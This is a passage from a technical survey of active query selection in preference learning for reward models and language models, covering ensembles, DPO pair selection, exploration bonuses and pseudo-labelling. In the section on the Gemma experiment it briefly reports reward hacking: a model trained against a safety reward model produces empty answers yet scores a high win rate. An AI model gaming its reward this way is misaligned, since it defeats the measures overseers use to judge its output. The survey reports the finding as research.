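This test, too, could show only a small difference. Even when Gleave and Irving trained a model of this size on all 92,858 comparisons, it agreed with people only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The software could also choose only among pairs that someone had already labelled, and Gleave and Irving point out that newly made pairs might be more informative.

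Their second experiment is more revealing because it tests the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on answers drawn from those predictions, so they knew the exact answer noise for every pair. If ensemble variance is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty, it should be high where the ensemble's predictions are far from the truth. The rank correlation between variance and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, variance accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error, so a rule that uses it to pick pairs can't be much better than chance.

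Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions with larger models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs of answers. One of their selection rules, InfoMax, uses the spread of an ensemble's rewards to set upper and lower bounds on each preference probability, and picks the pair with the widest gap between the bounds. A language model supplied the labels. The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model improved after training on the chosen pairs.

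| | InfoMax | Random pairs | Smallest difference that the team counts as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, on the RewardBench 2 test | +0.297 | +0.278 | 0.02 |
| Language model trained directly on the pairs, average of four tests | +0.016 | +0.046 | 0.008 |

InfoMax made no clear difference to the reward model and made the language model worse. Melikidze and colleagues argue that reducing uncertainty and producing good training pairs are different goals. Direct preference optimisation learns from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, and the most uncertain pair may not contain much contrast.

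*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports the clearest positive result, using disagreement to choose prompts. The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in the ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. Prompts with widely scattered votes go to the labeller, here a fixed reward model used in place of a person. The ensemble assigns the preferences for the remaining prompts.

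As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random. In three paired runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing by disagreement did better overall every time, and its average win rate was higher at every label budget. Three wins out of three would happen by luck one time in eight. The consistency across budgets adds some reassurance, although results at neighbouring budgets in the same run are not independent.

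However, the control doesn't show that the labeller's answers were more informative. Under random choice, the ensemble has to label many of the prompts on which its members disagree, where it is probably wrong more often. Some or all of the gain could come from avoiding those bad labels. Separating the two effects would require training only on the labeller's answers, with and without selection.

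### Why the gains are so uneven

Small ensembles explain part of the problem. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, the correlation rose with every increase in ensemble size, and they suggest that thousands of members might be enough. That seems optimistic, because going from three members to 42 should remove most of the sampling error in the variance, yet the correlation rose by only 0.11. Zhou and Biyik also found that their method still outperformed the others when every method drew only five reward functions, so its advantage didn't depend on having a larger sample.

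Gleave and Irving suspect that the members are too similar because they all start from the same pretrained model. One can write the error of member k on a given pair as

error_k = c + e_k,

where c is the part that all members share and e_k is the member's own. Disagreement depends only on the e_k. If c accounts for 80% of the typical squared error, the spread reflects the other 20%, whether there are three members or three thousand. Averaging has the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble of n reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n if their errors are independent and unbiased, but adding members does not remove a shared mistake.

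In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much pretraining contributes to shared errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They turned each model into five reward models per task, giving 25 for each size and task. On ordinary test data, all 25 were about equally accurate.

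When the researchers used one reward model to pick the best of several answers, other reward models from the same pretrained model scored its choice higher than reward models from a different one did. Two reward models from different pretrained models picked different winners out of 16 answers more than half the time on two of the tasks. An ensemble built from a single pretrained model therefore understates how uncertain the reward is, and the gap did not close in larger models.

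Separate pretraining did not remove all the shared errors either. A chatbot trained on the average of five separately pretrained reward models wrote about half its answers as lists. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected ones. Because every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to lists, a disagreement rule would have been unlikely to ask people about them, although people's answers could have corrected the error.

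Eisenstein and colleagues studied how ensembles affect the trained policy and did not use them to select comparisons, so their results support Gleave and Irving's explanation only indirectly. Shared pretraining can't explain the failures in games and simulated robots, because the reward models there started from random weights.

Easy tasks are a better explanation there. If any varied set of clips shows that faster running is better, choosing clips carefully adds nothing. But on an easy task disagreement sampling should tie with random choice, and in Christiano's test it sometimes did worse. Outliers could be the reason, because the networks may disagree most about unusual behaviour that the policy will soon stop producing, such as a robot twitching on its back. Labelling those clips would then do little to improve the reward model on the behaviour that matters.

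None of these experiments isolates the effect of outliers, and earlier research cited by Eisenstein and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. That research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between the two answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The rule would then pick too few unusual clips, not too many. Which happens probably depends on the networks and the task.

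Ambiguous pairs are easier to test for. Singhal and colleagues discard a pair if the ensemble members' predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a prediction between 0.29 and 0.71. Removing this filter made little difference for most of training and lowered the win rate slightly in the second half. Answer noise can therefore be only a small part of the explanation in their experiment, where the labeller was a reward model that gave consistent answers. Answer noise could have a larger effect with human labellers.

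### Making the members differ where there are no data

Training each member on a different resample creates disagreement only about what appears in the comparisons. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and no labelled clip contains glass, so no resample does either. If training includes a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, a common guard against overfitting, all members end up with a glass weight of exactly zero. For two clips that differ only in how the robot handles glass, every member predicts a probability of 0.5 that the first is preferred. The variance is zero even though the training data contains no information about which clip is better.

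Randomised prior functions, which Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed in 2018, give each member a different opinion to start from. The reward that member k assigns to behaviour x is the sum of two networks:

r_k(x) = f_k(x) + β p_k(x).

The network p_k has fixed random weights, and β sets its strength. Training adjusts only f_k. For behaviour that resembles the labelled clips, f_k learns to compensate for p_k, so the members' predictions become similar. For unfamiliar behaviour, f_k has not been trained to compensate, so the random networks keep the predictions different.

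Singhal and colleagues use a closely related method. They add a penalty to the training loss of each member,

λ ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖²,

where w_k are the member's current weights and w_k⁰ are its random starting weights. With a weighted sum of features, this works just like a randomised prior, because the starting weights act as the fixed part and the penalty applies only to what training adds. In the glass example, two members might start with glass weights of +1 and −1. Without relevant labels the weights stay there. If the clips differ by 2 on the glass feature, the members predict 0.88 and 0.12, and the pair goes to a person. The answer then pushes both weights in the same direction. Singhal and colleagues did not test their method without this penalty, so its share of the gain is unknown.

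Epistemic neural networks reduce the computation that large ensembles require. Such a network takes both the behaviour and a random number or vector, called an index, as input. Each value of the index produces a different plausible reward function, so one network can supply as many as needed. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which each index value identifies one member.

The aim is to accurately predict several answers together. Suppose two people with the same reward function independently judge the same pair of clips. If the clips are equally good, they will agree half the time. If the reward function is equally likely to imply a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of preferring the first clip, they will agree 82% of the time. The average prediction for a single answer is 0.5 in both cases, so only the joint prediction shows that another label would be useful in the second case.

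For language models, researchers usually build an epistemic neural network as a set of small networks, or heads, on top of one large pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. The large model processes each answer once, and each head turns the result into a reward. Adding a head costs very little, which makes it practical to have many more members. (The next section covers a Google DeepMind experiment from 2026 with an ensemble of 100.)

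This design solves the problem of the ensemble's size, but the heads still share the same pretraining. If the large model represents a subtly wrong answer and a correct one in the same way, every head will rate the two equally good. Melikidze and colleagues used this kind of network for InfoMax, and InfoMax still did not clearly beat random choice. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that epistemic neural networks can also underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

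Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately instead of one large one. That would address the shared errors more directly, but a larger pretrained model needs fewer comparisons to begin with, so an ensemble of smaller ones would have to select comparisons well enough to make up the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, so researchers could test this directly at a modest scale by comparing random selection with selection by an ensemble that shares its pretraining and by one that does not.

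## How much does choosing queries save when training language models?

Reported savings for language models range from nothing to a factor of ten, and a team at Google DeepMind projects a factor of 1,000. Much of the spread comes from which baseline researchers use and whether the answers train a reward model or train the language model directly.

### What there is to choose

Each comparison used to train a language model consists of a prompt and a pair of answers. Singhal's team chose prompts, and Melikidze's team chose two of 30 answers to a given prompt. A team can also choose the prompt and the answers together by scoring every combination of a prompt and two answers.

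Choosing prompts before the model writes any answers also saves computation. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues predicted which prompts the model would learn most from and generated answers only for those. Training three small models this way took a third as much computation without hurting the results. It saved no human labels, because a reward model judged which answers were better.

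Researchers can choose queries from a fixed pool of answer pairs or from new answers that the language model generates during training. A fixed pool that people have already compared, like Gleave and Irving's, provides real human judgements, but its answers don't change as the model improves. New answers do change with the model, but nobody has compared them yet, so researchers usually use a simulated labeller.

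### Asking about answers that might be the best

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model and left the language model, Google's small Gemini Nano, unchanged. Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a rule chose two of them to compare. A larger reward model, fitted to human comparisons, simulated the labeller. Given the same pair twice, it made the same choice 62% of the time on average, close to the 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators.

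The team tried four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers that the current reward model scores highly and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair with the largest variance in predictions across an ensemble of ten small networks.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes its favourite answer. It then draws members until one has a different favourite, which becomes the second answer.

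To test a reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of 100 new answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The labeller then compared that pick with an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. Over five runs, double Thompson sampling did best. Passive exploration needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it keeps comparing answers already known to be poor. Suppose half the ensemble gives one good answer a 0.73 chance of beating another, and half gives it 0.27. For two bad answers, the predictions are 0.95 and 0.05. The variance is 0.05 for the good pair and 0.20 for the bad pair, so infomax compares the bad answers. Double Thompson sampling doesn't, because no member of the ensemble rates either of them highest.

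Part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing better answers to compare, rather than from using uncertainty estimates. Passive exploration trains the reward model on ordinary answers, but the test requires it to recognise the best of 100. Boltzmann exploration also beat passive exploration, and it did so only by choosing better answers. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than Boltzmann exploration, and that difference is better evidence for the value of uncertainty estimates than the full tenfold saving.

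### Updating the language model after every batch

Several of the same researchers then trained both models together. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and processed them in batches of 64:

1. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs.
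2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner of each pair, and the software selects the pair with the greatest variance across the members.
3. A simulated labeller, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, chooses the better answer.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 new choices.
5. The language model learns from the updated reward model and writes the answers for the next batch.

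The task in one prompt was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the greatest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between the first two gives some information about which answer is right, but the answers in the second pair mean the same thing.

In step 5, the algorithm makes an answer Y more or less likely depending on how it should fare against another answer, Y′. The strength of the push is

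P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε.

If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of winning, the first two terms come to +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. The small positive number ε, called an affirmative nudge, is added to both. With an ε of 0.05, the pushes would be +0.35 and −0.25.

Without the nudge, the language model improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The nudge may help because a negative push makes an answer less likely without indicating what should replace it. The nudge shifts the balance towards reinforcing answers the model already gives.

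### Two gains in one number

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Answers that the labeller compares | When the language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the original model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest model | After every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two random answers out of 16 from the current model | After every 64 labels |
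| Information-directed | The pair with the greatest variance out of 16 answers from the current model | After every 64 labels |

Each trained model was scored by how often the labeller preferred its answer to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000.

This tenfold saving compares the last row of the table with the first, so it combines the effects of frequent updates and choosing queries. Only the gap between the last two rows shows the effect of choosing queries alone. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves but quantify only the combined saving. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training, so choosing queries must account for less than the full factor of ten.

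The offline baseline is also easy to beat. Lambert notes that developers already prefer comparisons of answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so the periodic algorithm is closer to normal practice. At 20,000 labels, though, the periodic algorithm has not made its first update, so it is no better than the offline one.

The selection rule is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. One likely reason it does better here is that the 16 answers now come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer comparisons go to poor answers. The language model also relies less on the labelled pairs. It learns from each of them, but also from the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, both on the same prompts and on a further 64 prompts per batch that nobody labels. A labelled pair can therefore be useful just by improving the reward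 model, even if its two answers are similar in quality.

The method generates more answers per label than the offline algorithm, but not many in total for what it achieves. It generates about 32 per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. The offline algorithm generates about four per label, two for the labeller and two more when it trains the language model, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

A bigger concern is that the same simulated labeller gave the labels and judged the result. If it overrates a certain style, a model can raise its win rate by exploiting this, and a more efficient algorithm will learn to do so sooner. In an extreme case, described in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model against a reward model for safety. By the end, all 16 of its sampled answers were empty, yet the same reward model gave it a win rate above 70%. The example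 answers in the Gemma experiment are coherent, so nothing this extreme happened there, but a second judge would have made the tenfold saving more convincing.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment either. The prompts come from an internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues project that with 1 million labels, their algorithm would match offline training on 1 billion. They get this figure by fitting a curve of the following form to each algorithm's win rates:

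w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve gives a win rate of 50%, and b controls how fast the remaining gap to 100% closes. Let E stand for the efficient algorithm and O for the offline one. The efficient algorithm with n labels matches the offline algorithm with m labels when

(n/a_E)^(−b_E) = (m/a_O)^(−b_O),

which gives

m = a_O (n/a_E)^(b_E/b_O).

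The gain is m/n. If ρ is the ratio b_E/b_O, then

gain(n) = C n^(ρ − 1),

where C does not depend on n. With equal exponents, ρ is 1 and the gain is the same at every budget. If ρ is above 1, the gain grows without limit.

The two reported gains determine ρ. As n rises 50-fold, from 20,000 labels to 1 million, the gain rises 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. So 50^(ρ − 1) = 100, which gives ρ − 1 = ln 100 / ln 50 = 1.18. This makes ρ about 2.2, so the exponent for the efficient algorithm is about 2.2 times the offline one. If offline training needed 1,000 times as many labels to halve its gap to 100%, the efficient algorithm would need only about 24 times as many.

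Small errors in the exponents greatly change the projected gain. If the gain at 20,000 labels stayed at ten, an exponent ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at 1 million labels, and a ratio of 2.6 would give about 5,200. The projection also goes far beyond the data. One million labels is five times the number of training prompts, and 1 billion is 5,000 times the number of labels in the largest offline run.

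The formula can't be right for very few or very many labels. As n approaches zero, it gives a win rate of minus infinity, but with no labels the model is unchanged, so it ties with itself and should score 50%. With unlimited labels the formula gives 100%, which is impossible if the original model already gives the best possible answer to some prompts, because no model can score more than 50% on those. If they make up a tenth of all prompts, the average win rate cannot exceed 95%.

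Counting labels stops being a useful way to compare algorithms when performance nears a ceiling. If the offline curve levels off below the efficient one, no number of offline labels can match it, and the gain becomes infinite. If the efficient curve levels off first, the gain stops growing and then shrinks as the offline algorithm catches up. In the 2024 experiment, every curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to how small the trainable part of the reward model was. The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain comes from the fitted curves, and no experiment has come close to testing it.

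### A saving with real human answers

Savings were smaller in an experiment that used real people's choices. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called BAL-PM on fixed pools of summaries that people had already compared. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection for summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles.

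The Reddit result is notable because Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from ensemble variance on the same kind of data. Melo and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates and near-duplicates within each batch. BAL-PM therefore adds a second term to the usual score:

score = U + β [log D − ψ(k + 1)/d].

U is the mutual information between a label and the reward function, estimated with an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model. The term in brackets depends only on the prompt. D measures the prompt's distance from its neighbours in the language model's internal representation, k is the number of prompts already chosen from that neighbourhood, and d is the dimension of the representation. The function ψ grows roughly logarithmically. So a prompt scores well if it is unusual and the software has chosen few others like it.

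After each pick, the software updates k but keeps U fixed until the next round of training, so assembling a varied batch takes little compute. The bracketed term can be computed without preference labels, so it is useful even when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor.

Melo and colleagues measured these savings using the probability the reward model gave to the choices people actually made. The 33% and 68% therefore don't directly measure how well a language model trained on the reward model's scores performs.

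### When the chosen pairs train the language model directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats the language model as its own reward model. The implicit reward of an answer is

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the current model and π₀(y) is its probability under the original one. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

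In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) select the pairs whose implicit rewards differ most, which are those the model is most certain about. This is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They aim to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, because DPO corrects those most strongly.

The experiments trained two models with about 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 as the labeller and nine runs per setting. On movie reviews, selecting queries instead of choosing them at random raised the win rate from 76% to 82% with 256 labels, from 84% to 87% with 512, and from 88% to 90% with 768. By interpolation, random choice would have needed about 450 labels to reach 82% and about 700 to reach 87%, so selection saved roughly 40% of the labels at 256 and a quarter at 512. On summaries of Reddit posts, selection raised the win rate from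 56% to 60% with 512 labels.

These experiments show a gain, but confident mistakes may not be the reason for it. If the model is confident about a pair, with an implicit reward difference of 2, the correction has a strength of 0.12 when the model is right and 0.88 when it is wrong. For a pair with no difference, the strength is always 0.5. So pairs with a difference of 2 get a stronger correction on average only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. Pairs with a large reward difference may instead make better training examples because their answers differ more.

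Oh and colleagues tested a version of this rule on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The software first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest reward difference. Across 27 combinations of model, labeller and type of prompt, with three runs each, training on random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17. When GPT-5 was both the labeller and the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of contests against its starting version after training on random pairs, and 49.0% after training on selected ones. Selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181.

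The one clear benefit of selecting pairs was stability. When a weak reward model labelled the pairs and the prompts tested harmlessness, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs lost an average of 12 percentage points on general ability tests, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the average loss was 0.4 points.

The two results are compatible. The advantage that Muldrew and colleagues found on movie reviews was already shrinking between 256 and 768 labels, and Oh and colleagues used datasets of about 10,000 pairs. Oh's team also used newer models, which may have needed less guidance. Their results don't contradict those of Asghari and colleagues either, who used a different rule and a separate reward model. When Asghari's team trained without a reward model, they got better results than with offline training, but results well short of those from their online algorithm.

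Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, request a label when the implicit reward difference is small, so their rule picks the pairs that Muldrew's rule would leave out. The language model labels the remaining pairs itself. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a better average score on six general tests than one trained with ordinary DPO, using about half the labels.

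| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, full run | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Ordinary DPO, earlier checkpoint | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selected pairs only | 38,000 | 58.46 |
| Selected pairs, plus the model's own labels for the rest | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Most of the apparent saving was available without selecting queries. Ordinary DPO gained only 0.06 points from the last 26,000 labels, so leaving those out would have saved almost half of all the labels with hardly any loss in score. Training on the selected pairs alone did slightly worse than ordinary DPO did with fewer labels. The advantage in the last row therefore depends on the model's own labels, or pseudo-labels, which the next section covers. It also depends on a single test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Ordinary DPO with all the labels scored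 higher on the average of the other five tests.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, bring D-optimal design to language models. Instead of a short list of known features, ActiveDPO uses the gradient of an answer's implicit reward, which shows how each of the model's weights would have to change to raise that reward. If g is the difference between the gradients of two answers, the software picks the pair with the largest

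gᵀ V⁻¹ g,

where V is the design matrix for the pairs already chosen. Pairs that would change the model in a new direction score highest.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so the software computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses each one to around 8,000 numbers. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because shorter answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise be chosen too often. Lin and colleagues report better results than existing selection methods on several models and datasets. Their proof covers a simpler kind of neural network, and they argue that its conclusions carry over to language models.

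### Contrast can save more than uncertainty

The largest saving with DPO comes from choosing pairs of unequal quality. Melikidze and colleagues found that their infomax rule made DPO worse than random choice did. Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, also did worse than random choice, because it finds two strong answers that often differ too little to learn from.

Double reverse Thompson sampling therefore reverses half of that method. It draws two plausible reward functions, then takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other. A second new rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin. With 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs, both rules produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs did, reducing the number of labels needed by a factor of six to twelve.

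The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full set. That is about a third fewer pairs, similar to the reduction Melo and colleagues found for Reddit summaries. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety among pairs helps a reward model more than contrast within them, and random pairs are already varied.

The result for DPO is less impressive when compared with a baseline that uses no labels. The baseline pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and always marks the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average score by 0.137, compared with 0.127 for double reverse Thompson sampling, 0.120 for DeltaUCB and 0.046 for random pairs. If DPO mostly needs contrast between the two answers, a difference in model size can provide it without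 any labels.

The free method's pairs raised a reward model's score by only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs, and they worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. The new selection rules did well in all three cases. Enough random pairs also gave good results with the two alternatives, so the number of queries saved depends on the training algorithm as well as the selection rule.

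### Bonuses for unfamiliar answers

All these rules pick from answers that a language model has already written. If the model never writes a good answer, no rule can pick one. An exploration bonus changes the policy itself, so that the model writes answers whose quality is still uncertain.

The theoretical algorithm from which Ji and colleagues derived their method uses the standard form. It scores each answer y as

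estimated reward of y relative to a baseline answer + β × uncertainty of that estimate.

An answer can score well because it is good or because it gets a bonus for being unfamiliar. If an unfamiliar answer is poor, comparisons soon show this and the bonus shrinks. If rewards are a weighted sum of d known features, the algorithm needs on the order of d²/Δ² comparisons however long it runs, where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and any worse one.

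Uncertainty is hard to estimate for a whole language model. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) estimates it by running the model several times, with different random parts switched off each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Tengyang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the estimate altogether. It minimises

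DPO loss + α × Σ log π(y₀),

where the answers y₀ come from the original model. The second term makes the model less likely to repeat what the original model would have written, and so moves probability towards answers that it has rarely tried. If those turn out to be worse, the DPO loss pulls the probability back.

Under XPO's guarantee, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards. According to *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, all earlier algorithms of this kind share this weakness, with or without active exploration. It matters most when preferences are heavily skewed, as they are for questions with objectively correct answers.

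The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Suppose two new answers have rewards 5 and 6 points higher than the original model's answer. The first loses to the original about once in 150 comparisons, and the second about once in 400. Telling them apart this way takes hundreds of comparisons, because almost every result is the same. If their rewards are 10 and 11 points higher, the first loses only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Comparing the two new answers with each other is far more informative, because the better one wins 73% of the time regardless of the original answer's reward.

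The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, bases its exploration bonus on the probability that a response is preferred, rather than on its reward. That probability can't exceed 1, however large the rewards become. The number of comparisons in SE-POPO's guarantee grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. In experiments, it also learned more per comparison than other methods, both with and without exploration bonuses.

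## Can a reward model label its own training pairs?

A reward model can label its own training pairs through pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's confident predictions like human answers. Active selection instead sends people the pairs whose labels the model can't yet predict confidently. Pseudo-labels help most when human answers are scarce, and they do harm when the model's confident predictions are wrong.

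### How SURF works

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, took pseudo-labelling from image recognition and added it to PEBBLE, the method for training simulated robots. The reward model minimises

loss on human-labelled pairs + λ × loss on pseudo-labelled pairs with confidence above τ.

Each training step has four parts:

1. The software draws a batch of human-labelled pairs and μ times as many unlabelled pairs, all at random.
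2. The reward model predicts the winner of each unlabelled pair. The software drops the pair unless the predicted probability exceeds the threshold τ.
3. The software crops the clips in all the remaining pairs.
4. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model on both kinds of pair, with λ setting the weight of the pseudo-labels.

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. They set μ to 4 because many unlabelled pairs fail the threshold. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a threshold τ corresponds to a reward difference of ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is 2.9 for a threshold of 0.95, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. These thresholds are less strict than they look, because a clip's reward is a sum over 60 time steps. On a scale from −1 to 1, an average advantage of 0.08 per step is enough to pass 0.99.

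Temporal cropping cuts both clips to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, and starts each at a random point. The label stays the same, on the assumption that a person would still prefer the same clip. The lengths must match because each clip's rewards are summed, and a longer clip would have more of them. Cropping also turns each human answer into many slightly different training pairs.

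### What can a confident pair teach?

It is not obvious why pseudo-labels should help, because they follow from the answers already collected and so add no information about what the person wants. Each one also provides a very weak training signal. At a confidence of 0.99, the slope of the loss is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a human answer to a pair to which the model gives even odds. Any new information has to come from the unlabelled clips.

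Cropping could partly explain why pseudo-labels help. The reward model labels the full clips but trains on the cropped ones, where its prediction may be less certain. If its confidence in the label falls from 0.99 to 0.8, the training signal is 20 times stronger, and the model learns to give consistent answers to similar clips. But on a two-legged walking task with 100 comparisons, Park and colleagues found that pseudo-labels improved considerably on PEBBLE even without cropping. Cropping also helped without pseudo-labels, and combining the two worked best.

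Park and colleagues also point to entropy minimisation, the principle that a classifier should make confident predictions on unlabelled data. This assumes that the boundary between the two answers lies where there are few examples. Yet a prediction of 0.99 has only 0.08 bits of entropy left to remove. A threshold of 0.95 lets in pairs with up to 0.29 bits and gave worse results, probably because it also let in more wrong labels.

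The most plausible explanation is that training on confident pairs changes the predictions for other pairs. Suppose a reward model has learned to give 2.5 points per unit of speed and nothing for upright posture. In an unlabelled pair, clip A scores 2 units higher than clip B on both features. The reward difference is 5, so the model assigns a probability of 0.993 to A being preferred. Training on this pseudo-label raises the weights of speed and posture equally, although no human has given feedback on posture. After thousands of such pairs, the model will also give a higher reward to the more upright of two equally fast robots. This is useful if good walkers are upright, but a mistake if the two features only happened to occur together. No experiment in *SURF* isolates this effect.

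### Savings on top of other savings

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six robot-arm tasks and three walking or running tasks, with five runs each and a simulated labeller that never made mistakes. On Window Open, where a robot arm slides a window open, SURF with 400 comparisons performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward function, while PEBBLE with 400 was far behind. PEBBLE had needed 2,500 comparisons, about six times as many, but that figure comes from the earlier PEBBLE study, not from running PEBBLE at several budgets in the same experiment.

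On the two-legged walking task, SURF did better than PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons, and the gains were largest at 50 and 100.

Both methods chose their human comparisons by ensemble disagreement and used PEBBLE's unsupervised pretraining, so SURF's gain was in addition to any gain from those two techniques. Pseudo-labelling complements active selection because it uses pairs that active selection does not choose.

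The thresholds would be harder to set with real people. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of human answers are random. If so, a person picks the better clip at most 95% of the time, and an accurate prediction of the person's answer could never pass a threshold of 0.99. Park and colleagues used different thresholds for different tasks. A developer with 100 human answers and no true reward function would struggle to find the right threshold.

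### How confident mistakes survive

Pseudo-labels can be accurate overall and still reinforce the reward model's mistakes. Suppose that in 2% of pairs, one clip shows a smooth movement that damages the robot and the other a jerky but safe one. Among 100 human comparisons there are two such pairs, and people choose the safe clip both times. The reward model has mostly learned that smooth movement is good, so it predicts with high confidence that people would prefer the damaging clip. If it then labels 1,000 more pairs and gets only the 20 pairs of this kind wrong, its labels are 98% accurate, but the training set now contains 20 wrong labels and two right ones for such pairs.

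If the labels stay fixed during training and the model can adjust its prediction for these pairs separately, the best fit gives the damaging clip a probability of 20/22, or 0.91. All 20 wrong labels then pass a threshold of 0.8 again in the next round, but a threshold of 0.99 excludes them, so the two human answers can correct the model. If no person has compared such a pair, there are no human labels to correct the mistake.

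Cropping can also cause errors. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a "similarity trap", in which two nearly identical clips deserve opposite labels. For example, a car that drives smoothly is better than one that weaves, unless the smooth driver hits a pedestrian. If the collision happens in the first step of a 60-step clip, ten of the 11 possible 50-step crops leave it out. Those crops show only smooth driving but keep the label that the full clip received because of the collision.

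Kang and colleagues added four forms of semi-supervised learning (learning from labelled and unlabelled data together) to PEBBLE and tested them with three runs per task. Three of the methods trained the reward model to give the same output when the numbers describing the robot's state changed by up to 0.5%. These methods matched or beat plain pseudo-labelling on two walking tasks but did poorly on two robot-arm tasks, where small differences in position can decide whether a grip succeeds.

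The proposed remedy, peer regularisation, subtracts a penalty computed by giving each pair the label of another pair chosen at random. This discourages the model from giving every pair the same answer and pushes its predictions towards 0 or 1. It helped on the robot-arm tasks and hurt on the walking tasks, so a developer would have to know in advance how much small differences matter.

The clearest example of a model misled by its own labels comes from mathematics problems, not preferences. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models by reinforcement learning, treating each model's most common answer to a problem as correct. Performance rose at first and then collapsed. The labels had been getting less accurate before the collapse, because each wrong label made the same answer more common in the next round. When the researchers removed the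 wrong labels, training stayed stable.

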